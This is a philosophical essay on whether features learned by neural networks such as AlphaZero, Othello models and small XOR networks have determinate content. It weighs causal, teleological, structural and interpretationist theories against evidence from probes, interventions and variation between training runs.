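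AlphaZero's training games complicate the example. Early in training, its moves are close to random, and a player who chose evenly among a queen, rook, bishop and knight would pick the bishop in a quarter of promotions. Both networks may therefore have trained on some positions where one player had two bishops on squares of the same colour. As play improved, such positions would have become rare, and the earlier ones would have dropped out of the store of recent games. So whether the two properties are co-extensive in a network's training depends on which part of the training one counts.

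The networks might also agree in the constructed positions for a reason unrelated to the value of the bishop pair. AlphaZero's input doesn't mark the colours of the squares, and its filters apply the same weights everywhere on the board. A network can count bishops by adding up entries in the input, but to tell whether a bishop is on a light or dark square, it has to work out where the bishop stands, for example from its distance to the edges. Both networks might therefore count bishops because counting is easier for this architecture. Their features would then respond to the number of bishops, while the pair's value would come from covering both colours. Theories of content differ over which of these properties the features would represent.

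### Four ways to turn an Othello board

With Othello, the problem is matching the features of two networks in the first place. An Othello game starts with white discs on d4 and e5 and black discs on d5 and e4. This position looks the same after a half-turn of the board or a reflection across either long diagonal. Counting the option of leaving the board alone, there are four symmetries. Quarter-turns and reflections across the middle of the board are not symmetries because they swap the colors of the starting discs.

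The rules are the same in every direction, so each symmetry turns any legal game into another legal game. For example, Black's four possible first moves are d3, c4, f5 and e6, and one of the symmetries maps each of them to any other.

Suppose two models have learned from random legal games, and researchers have only an unlabelled set of activations from each, with the distances between them, which reflect nothing except the structure of the game. If the activations match perfectly when each game is paired with itself, they match just as well when each game is paired with its reflection or with a version rotated by 180 degrees. Of the four equally good correspondences, only the correct one matches the first model's feature for c4 with the second model's feature for c4, while the others match it with the feature for d3, e6 or f5.

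The structure still distinguishes 18 kinds of square among the 60 playable ones, so a corner would never be matched to a square near the centre. But picking one of the four correspondences at random would match only 30% of the squares correctly on average. More training runs don't help, because each new network can be matched to the first in four ways, which gives 4⁹, or 262,144, equally good ways to match ten networks.

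Real networks are never perfectly symmetrical, because their random starting weights leave irregularities. But these irregularities differ between training runs, so they wouldn't help identify the right correspondence between two networks. A bias in the training games could help if both networks share it. When Li and colleagues removed one of the four first moves from their synthetic games, they removed the symmetry, because any rotation or reflection of the board would change which opening was missing. In principle, one could match two models trained on those games by structure alone.

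Researchers can choose among the four most easily by looking at the input. Both models receive the same symbol for the move c4, so researchers can give both a game that begins with c4 and see which features respond. This test uses the models' links to something outside them, which Fodor and Lepore thought a comparison of internal distances left out.

The same ambiguity affects claims that a model has learned the board's layout on its own. Yuan and Søgaard report up to 99% accuracy in what they call unsupervised grounding, where a model trained only on moves identifies the right places on a board without labelled examples. They present this as a counterexample to the view that such models can't solve the symbol grounding problem, which is how symbols come to be connected to things.

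But they also say they are testing whether the model learns the layout "up to isomorphism", that is, up to a relabelling that preserves the structure. If the games are perfectly symmetrical, no method that uses only structure can tell corner a1 from corner h8. A method that does identify the actual squares must be using an asymmetry in the games or some other information about which symbol goes with which square.

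### Black and white, or mine and yours?

Othello models also provide a real case of researchers describing the same kind of activations in two ways. As Yuan and Søgaard recount, Li and colleagues' linear probes did little better than chance at predicting whether a square was black, white or empty, so Li's team turned to probes with a hidden layer. In 2023, Nanda and colleagues instead used linear probes to predict whether each disc belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), and got the error rate below 10%.

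A short calculation shows how the labels could make such a difference. For an occupied square, let c be 1 if the disc is black and −1 if it is white. Let t be 1 if Black is to move and −1 if White is. The mine/yours label is then m = tc, which is 1 for the mover's own discs. Multiplying by t gives c = tm, so anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert either label into the other.

Suppose the activations contain m and t along separate directions. A linear probe can read m from one direction. To predict c, it can only calculate a weighted sum of m and t, but c depends on their product. If all four combinations of m and t are equally common, c is uncorrelated with either, and the best linear probe does no better than guessing. A probe with a hidden layer can calculate the product and recover c.

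The single direction that carries m is high for black discs when Black is to move and for white discs when White is to move, so it is correctly described as "mine", not "black". But the activations as a whole also contain t, which encodes whose turn it is, so they determine a disc's colour as well as its owner. If 50 models all had this arrangement, a researcher would find that they had converged on black and white when using flexible probes, and on mine and yours when using linear ones. Both findings would be right about what can be decoded, so convergence isn't a reason to prefer either description of the activations as a whole.

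An intervention could show which description fits the model's later computations. Researchers could shift the activations for one square from "yours" towards "mine", once with Black to move and once with White. If the shift means "mine", the model should predict the legal moves for a board with a black disc on that square when Black is to move, and a white disc when White is. If it means "black", the model should predict the legal moves for a board with a black disc there both times.

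Labelling discs as "mine" and "yours" also means a model needs only one set of computations for both players, because a move is legal if it traps the opponent's discs between the mover's own, whichever colour they are. That could lead separate training runs to the same solution. In AlphaZero, agreement on "mine" would show much less, because its input already presents the board from the viewpoint of the side to move.

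A finer distinction remains between a disc that belongs to the player about to move and one that belongs to the player who didn't make the last move. These are usually the same disc. They differ only when a player has no legal move and must pass, so that the opponent moves twice in a row. The models' vocabulary contains only the 60 playable squares, with no symbol for a pass, so a model has to infer a pass from the board. Positions after a pass could distinguish these two candidates, much as positions with two bishops on one colour would in chess.

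In a philosophical account of understanding that draws some of its cases from games, Freeborn argues that networks' representations are often misaligned with the natural variables of the domain. Othello raises the question of which variables are natural. People record games in terms of black and white, but the labels "mine" and "yours" fit the rule about legal moves better. A network can therefore seem misaligned because its interpreter started with the less suitable labels.

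Freeborn also requires an internal model to track real patterns in its target. He adopts Daniel Dennett's view that a pattern is real if a finite description of it compresses the data and supports predictions better than chance. Describing the pieces as black and white passes this test if one also knows whose turn it is, and so does describing them as mine and yours. A realist about patterns can therefore accept both descriptions. Freeborn further requires stable "bridge principles" that connect the internal model to its target. In Othello, these would include the link between each input symbol and a square, which also picks out one of the four symmetrical correspondences.

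### What would fix the content?

Philosophers call the general difficulty the disjunction problem. If a feature responds to the bishop pair and also, by a quirk of the weights, to an odd arrangement of queens, it might represent the bishop pair and respond to the queens by mistake, or it might correctly represent "the bishop pair or those queens". A theory of content has to explain what makes one of these true. The blog post *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?* describes a conversation in which three philosophers with ties to Rutgers University said the consensus there was that nobody had properly solved the problem. Its author thought the leading theories had nonetheless made important progress.

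On causal theories, a feature represents whatever reliably activates it under suitable conditions. Its content therefore depends on how its own network responds to positions, not on how other networks respond. Agreement between runs can still suggest that a response isn't a quirk. If only one network in 50 responds to the odd arrangement of queens, the response is probably an accident of that network's weights, though a causal theorist would still have to explain why accidental responses don't count towards the feature's content.

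*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) discusses two tests that can narrow down a feature's content: what activates the feature, and how it affects the model's output. The paper's example is a feature in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. Its strongest activations occurred only when the Golden Gate Bridge was present, which suggests that it isn't a feature for bridges or famous landmarks in general. When researchers held the feature at ten times its usual maximum, Claude claimed to be the bridge.

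In chess, the equivalent tests would check that a bishop-pair feature stays inactive for two knights or two rooks, and that changing the feature alters the network's move or evaluation. The first test can rule out broader properties, such as having any two matching pieces, and the second can rule out a correlation that has no effect on the network's output. The tests can't show whether the feature represents having two bishops or having bishops on both square colours unless some test positions have two bishops on the same colour.

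On teleological theories, a state gets the function of representing something from its history, much as a heart has the function of pumping blood because hearts that pumped blood helped earlier animals survive. These theories allow for error because a state can fail to perform its function. Beckmann and Queloz report Mollo and Millière's argument that training is also a form of selection, and so gives a network's internal states functions of this kind.

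The theories differ on what the function is. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Fred Dretske holds that learning gives a state control over behaviour because the state indicates something, and that the state then represents that thing. Ruth Millikan looks at the mechanisms that use the state and the conditions under which using it has led to success. Karen Neander looks at what the mechanism that produces it was selected to respond to. The standard example is a frog that snaps at small, dark, moving things, which in its pond are usually flies. For Neander, the frog's visual state represents something small, dark and moving, while for Millikan it represents food.

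The bishop example has the same structure. Suppose all 50 networks count bishops, even in the constructed positions, and their later layers raise the evaluation whenever the count reaches two. On Neander's approach, the features plausibly represent two bishops, because that is what they respond to. On Millikan's, there is a good case that they represent bishops on both colours, because covering both colours is what made the higher evaluation correct during training. The networks agree in every position anyone could construct, but the two theories still assign the features different contents.

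Agreement between runs does matter somewhat on a teleological theory. If networks with unrelated starting weights keep developing a feature, the feature is more likely to help them play and less likely to be a by-product with no function. To find out which property makes it useful, researchers would have to change the training. They could train new networks on a mixture of ordinary games and games in which each player starts with two bishops on the same colour. If these networks developed a feature that depended on covering both colours, that would support the Millikan-style description. It would be only indirect evidence about the original networks, which never trained on games with that starting position.

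Because history matters, even perfect agreement between networks might also fail to show that their features have determinate content. *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* (Lalor 1998) discusses a thought experiment in which an exact double of a person comes into existence by chance. A trained AlphaZero would have such a double if another network's random starting weights happened to equal its final weights. The two networks would have identical activations, and every probe and intervention would transfer between them. Yet on a strict historical theory, the untrained network's features would represent nothing, because no training process had selected them.

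Lalor defends a compromise in which the double's states can come to have content if the underlying structures persist for a reason that gives them a function. If the lucky network continued training and its bishop feature persisted because it helped the network win, the feature could come to have content.

Agreement between runs matters most under structural theories, on which a system represents something partly because the relations among its internal states mirror relations among the things those states stand for. Churchland's revised theory is an example, and Townsend takes the colour networks as support for this approach. If such relations help to fix content, two networks that share them also share part of what fixes their content.

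But structural correspondences are easy to find, because any set of states mirrors any equally large set of things under some mapping if one may choose the relations freely. In *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), Nicholas Shea therefore counts a correspondence as representational only if the system uses it and that use helps explain how the system performs its task. Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen (2019) cite Shea and Millikan for a similar requirement in neuroscience. They count information in the brain as a representation only if later neurons use it in a way that contributes to behaviour. Researchers can test this by manipulating neural activity.

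This requirement would settle the Othello case. All four correspondences preserve the structure of the game, but a model that receives the symbol for c4 has to keep track of c4 to predict legal moves there. If we read its feature for c4 as a feature for f5, we couldn't explain why its predictions are correct. To check that two training runs share a content on Shea's account, researchers would have to change the feature in each network and see whether the predictions for the same square change. They could use a match between the two sets of activations to choose which features to try.

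## Does variation between runs undermine determinate content?

Suppose that 50 AlphaZero runs all recognised the bishop pair, but nothing inside any network resembled anything inside the others. One might conclude that "represents the bishop pair" is only a label researchers apply, and that no fact about the networks makes it true. Three philosophers made a similar argument in 1990, using two very small networks.

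### Two networks that store the same fact

Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, asked what would follow for beliefs if human memory worked like a neural network. In everyday psychology, they argue, a belief is a separate state with a meaning, which can cause one action and play no part in another. In their example, a butler tells Inspector Clouseau that he spent the night at the village hotel and returned on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train is out of service. Either belief could lead him to conclude that the butler is lying, and we assume there is a fact about which one he used.

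Their Network A has 16 input units, four hidden units and one output, with 73 adjustable numbers. Eight digits of the input stand for the animal and eight for what it has. They trained the network to judge whether 16 statements were true, such as "Dogs have fur" (true) and "Fish have legs" (false). Training stopped once the output was above 0.9 for every true statement and below 0.1 for every false one. The network also gave the right answers for "Cats have legs" and "Cats have scales", which weren't in its training set.

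They trained Network B on the same statements plus "Fish have eggs". If each statement had its own place in the network, B would look like A with one part added. Instead, the two networks differed in many places, and no single difference corresponded to the new statement. The argument then runs as follows:

1. A and B both store the information that dogs have fur, as would countless other networks trained on slightly different lists.
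2. In terms of units, weights and activations, these networks have "no projectable features in common", meaning nothing that could support a general law.
3. Everyday psychology treats people who believe that dogs have fur as a genuine kind, about which general laws hold.
4. So if human memory works like these networks, there is no such thing as the belief that dogs have fur.

Ramsey and colleagues defend only this conditional and take no position on whether memory works this way. The parallel conclusion for chess networks would be that "represents the bishop pair" doesn't pick out a real kind of internal state.

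### Looking for similarity in the right place

Networks with different weights can carry out the same computation, so a difference in weights doesn't show that they have nothing in common. Reordering Network A's four hidden units gives 24 equivalent sets of weights. If the units use the standard S-shaped activation function, we can also reverse the signs of any unit's bias and all the weights into and out of it, then adjust the output's bias to compensate. The unit's activation changes from h to 1 − h, but the network's output stays the same. Together, these changes give 24 × 2⁴, or 384, different sets of weights that produce the same output for every input.

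A and B aren't disguised copies of each other in this way, but their activations might still be similar. When Network A receives "Dogs have fur", its hidden units take the values 21, 75, 73 and 12. Several critics, including Gary Cottrell, proposed that this pattern encodes the statement. Ramsey and colleagues replied that a belief can last for years, but the pattern exists only while the network is processing the statement. They also considered identifying the belief with a lasting disposition to produce the pattern. But they argued that a network's dispositions are so entangled that we can't say one was active while another was inactive.

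The point about duration doesn't apply to chess features, even if it holds for beliefs. Researchers who find a bishop-pair feature claim only that it is active while the network processes certain positions, so we should look for similarity in the activations. A and B share 16 statements, and the measure that Cottrell later applied with Laakso to colour networks could compare the 120 distances between those statements in A with the same distances in B. A high correlation would be a common feature described entirely in terms of activations, contrary to the claim in step 2 that these networks have none.

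Ramsey and colleagues concede that their argument would be in serious trouble if someone found that such networks encode statements separately in some hidden way. Egan (1995) reports in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* that Forster and Saidel described a simple distributed network in which one can add or delete a single representation. One could dispute whether the separable parts of that network are really distributed. In the chess network BT4, the effect of switching off single features suggests that at least some have a separate causal role in a given position.

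Egan also finds a gap in the Clouseau half of the argument. Even if no separate part of a network represents a statement, the representation could still have effects, unless representations spread across many units never cause anything. Ramsey and colleagues give no argument that they don't.

### One content, many mechanisms

Two networks might share a content even if their units and activations had nothing in common. Philosophers call it multiple realisation when physically different states play the same role. Hilary Putnam argued in the 1960s that an octopus could be in pain even though its nervous system is very different from ours. Jerry Fodor later made a similar point about money, noting that banknotes, cheques and strings of shell beads can all serve as payment without sharing any interesting physical property.

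Egan applies the idea to genes. Molecular genetics treats the gene for sickle cell anaemia as a single unit with a distinct effect, but biochemistry need not treat the structure that makes it up as a unit. Clark, in *Beyond Eliminativism*, likewise argues that a good high-level description can group together physically different mechanisms. Paul Smolensky, a leading theorist of neural-network models, likened the relation between these models and older models of the mind to the relation between quantum and classical mechanics. Ramsey and colleagues admit that quantum mechanics arguably didn't disprove the existence of the things classical mechanics describes.

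Multiple realisation makes shared content possible, but doesn't show that any two networks have it. Researchers would still need to find a higher-level similarity between two chess networks, such as a state in each that arises in the same positions and changes the evaluation in the same way.

### Three ways for two runs to differ

Whether variation bears on content depends on what varies. Two chess runs could differ in any of these ways:

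- Encoding: both networks represent the bishop pair, but in different units or directions.
- Weighting: both represent it, but it has more influence on one network's choice of moves.
- Concepts: one represents the bishop pair, while the other has no such feature and instead tracks how many squares each bishop controls.

On most theories, a difference in encoding does not undermine content. In *Dealing in Futures*, Clark recounts Paul and Patricia Churchland's example of a thermometer in which a certain height of red alcohol indicates 0°C. In a thermometer with a different tube, another height may indicate 0°C, but both thermometers measure temperature.

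Encodings can also vary within one network. Stich (1994), in *The Virtues, Challenges and Implications of Connectionism*, discusses a network that Jeffrey Elman built to predict the next word in a sequence. Each occurrence of a word has its own internal representation in this network because context affects the encoding. If the same content required the same encoding, no two occurrences of a word could have the same content in this network. Differences in encoding affect content only on theories that tie content to the relative positions of activations, and then only if those positions differ.

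People often weight the same concept differently. Two chess players can agree about which positions have the bishop pair while one values it at half a pawn and the other at a quarter. They can disagree about its value only because they are talking about the same thing. On a causal theory of content, a difference in weighting between networks doesn't change what a feature represents, since the same positions activate it.

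Functional-role theories, which tie a state's content to what the state does, are less straightforward. Beckmann and Queloz cite recent work by Yetman and Williams, who require, much as Shea does, that the model's use of a feature explain the model's success. Both weightings of the bishop pair could meet that standard. A stricter theory might make content depend on the exact size of every effect, but then a feature's content would change whenever training adjusted the weights that use it. That seems a good reason to let only part of a feature's role determine its content.

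If the runs have different concepts, their contents differ, but describing the difference means saying what each network represents, which assumes that both have contents. Run B's tracking of controlled squares gives us no reason to think that run A's feature represents nothing in particular. The variation does make it harder to generalise from A to other networks. Freeborn suggests that the competence of deep networks is often spread across locally reliable fragments. Two networks could divide the same skill into different fragments, so that few of their features would match.

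Variation can also cast doubt on a researcher's label, since a match that appears in only one run may be a coincidence. But even if the label is wrong, the feature may represent something else.

### Where the opening split belongs

The AlphaZero runs that split over how to answer the Ruy Lopez most likely differ in how they weigh the merits of Black's replies. All four favoured the same two replies, which suggests that they evaluate Black's needs similarly, and a slight difference in weighting could have determined which reply each run chose.

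This inference rests on the moves alone and isn't secure, because networks with different concepts can arrive at the same shortlist of moves. The networks might also evaluate the two replies identically and differ only in their policies, which would be a smaller difference than one in weighting.

With little compute, researchers could give each network the positions after 3...a6 and 3...Nf6 and compare its value head's outputs. If the two values are equal in every run, the preference probably lies in the policy alone. If each network's value head rates the position after its preferred move clearly higher, researchers could look for the features responsible. Finding different concepts across runs wouldn't show that those concepts lacked determinate content.

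### Must other networks agree?

Variation between runs implies indeterminate content only with a further premise, such as that a feature must also develop in separately trained networks to have determinate content. Ramsey and colleagues' concern with general laws gives some motivation for this premise, because scientists look for categories that recur, but a state found in only one network can still represent something definite.

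In some endgames, a player has only a king, a bishop and a pawn on the edge of the board, and the bishop can't control the corner square where the pawn would promote. If the defending king reaches that corner, the game is a draw. Suppose one training run in 50 produces a network with a feature for this situation. The feature lowers the network's evaluation, and when researchers switch it off, the network wrongly evaluates the position as winning.

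On a causal or teleological theory, the feature's content depends on its own network's responses or training history, so the other 49 runs don't affect it. If content required agreement between runs, training those 49 networks could change what the feature represents without changing any weights in the network that contains it.

A defender could reply that the general tendency of training to produce the feature is what matters, whether or not anyone trains more networks. But that tendency depends on which runs we count. The feature might arise in 2% of runs with AlphaZero's settings and in 60% with a larger network, and we can't tell from the first network which figure is relevant. Rarity is some evidence that a feature is a useless by-product, but in this example, switching the feature off has already shown that it helps the network evaluate the endgame.

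### If interpretation settles meaning

Variation matters more if meaning depends on interpretation. W. V. Quine argued that two conflicting translations could fit everything a speaker is disposed to say, and that there would be no fact about which is right. Donald Davidson similarly tied meaning to what a well-informed interpreter could work out by assuming that the speaker is mostly rational and right.

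Suppose two labels fit a feature in run A equally well, even after every test on A. An interpreter might prefer the one that also fits the other 49 runs, since one scheme for all the networks is simpler than 50 separate ones. If the runs vary, the interpreter can't break the tie this way. For a causal theorist, the tie may only mean that we don't know which label is right, while on a view like Quine's there may be no right label. An interpretationist could also insist on judging each network by itself, and then variation between runs would again be irrelevant.

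Daniel Dennett's version depends less on a system's internal workings. In a passage that Stich quotes, Dennett says that anything whose behaviour we can reliably predict by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires really has them, "whatever its innards". On this view, differences in encoding don't matter, so the argument of Ramsey and colleagues doesn't apply. Clark similarly suggests that when we ascribe a belief, we are commenting on a system's overall skills, not on a local inner state. But such theories assign contents to whole systems, so they offer little guidance on what a single feature in AlphaZero represents.

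Stich describes the standard objections to Dennett's test, which would count a robot as a believer even if it looked up every action in an enormous table or if Martians steered it from far away. To exclude such cases, Clark adds two conditions: anything with a concept must be able to judge that it misapplied the concept in the past, and must sometimes have conscious experiences involving it. Stich objects that his cat would then have no concepts. AlphaZero's network outputs only move probabilities and an expected result, so it can't express a judgement about its own past mistakes. By Clark's first condition, it would apparently have no concepts either, however closely its training runs agreed.

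### Many explanations of one network

A network's content is indeterminate if all the facts about that network fit more than one content equally well. A difference between two networks doesn't establish this, because each may have a different but definite content. Two incompatible explanations that fit the same network are much more relevant evidence.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for such explanations in a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. They trained it to compute XOR ("exclusive or"), which gives 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to check every part of it, which they did in two ways.

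In one approach, they started with the network's parts. They ran every possible sub-network by itself and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to label each sub-network's neurons as logic gates, such as AND or OR, that were consistent with the activations. They found 45,543 such labellings, an average of 535.8 per sub-network, even though they counted labellings that differed only by swapping the names 0 and 1 as the same.

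In the other approach, they started with two candidate algorithms for building XOR from simpler gates and searched for neurons that could compute each intermediate step. They tested each match by activation patching, checking whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. Both algorithms had perfect matches, 159 in all.

An invented network with two hidden units shows that these numbers are not counts of possible contents. One unit, s, is the sum of the inputs. The other, r, is 2s − 1, or zero if that is negative. The output is 3s − 2r, and anything above 0.5 counts as 1.

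| Inputs | s | r | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One is 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |

We could read s as OR and r as AND, which makes the output "s and not r". We could also count s as on only when it reaches 2, which makes it AND, and count r as on whenever it is at least 1, which makes it OR. The output is then "r and not s". Both readings fit every row of the table.

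An intervention can distinguish the two readings of r. With both inputs at 0, we set r to 1, its value when one input is 1. If r means AND, it still counts as off and the output should stay 0. If r means OR, it now counts as on and the output should become 1. The network gives −2, which counts as 0, so the OR reading fails. The AND reading predicts the output correctly for all nine combinations of s and r, while the OR reading is correct only for the three in the table.

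Some of the 45,543 labellings may fail in the same way, since they only had to pass the consistency test. The 85 sub-networks are also weaker evidence than they seem, because a sub-network that can perform the task alone may not be the one the full network uses. The two algorithms that passed the intervention test are stronger evidence, but the network could contain the steps of both, in which case both descriptions would be partly right.

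The problem persisted with other seeds and network sizes. As Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when they started with the parts of the network, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started with the algorithm. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match between algorithm and neurons. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 sub-networks that worked.

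By contrast, training a network on more logic gates at once, up to four, reduced the number of explanations, perhaps because the network had fewer neurons to spare for each gate. A chess network is far larger but also has far more to compute, so we can't tell from these experiments whether its features would have more or fewer competing explanations. Méloux and colleagues caution that results from such small networks may not carry over to large ones.

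Méloux and colleagues show that current tests don't always single out one explanation of a network, even when the simplest is preferred. This doesn't establish that no explanation is uniquely correct. They suggest stricter tests, such as requiring an explanation to cover all of a network's internal states, with a justification for anything it leaves out. If two explanations passed all these tests, and the network's training history didn't favour either, the case for indeterminacy would be much stronger.

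The choice of labels can also create ambiguity. In the invented network, s could be read as OR or AND if researchers consider only yes-or-no labels, but s takes three values and equals the number of inputs that are 1. Similarly, a chess feature whose activation rises with the number of bishops could be read as "has a bishop" or "has two bishops", depending on the threshold a researcher chooses. Before concluding that such a feature has no determinate content, researchers should check whether it represents a number.
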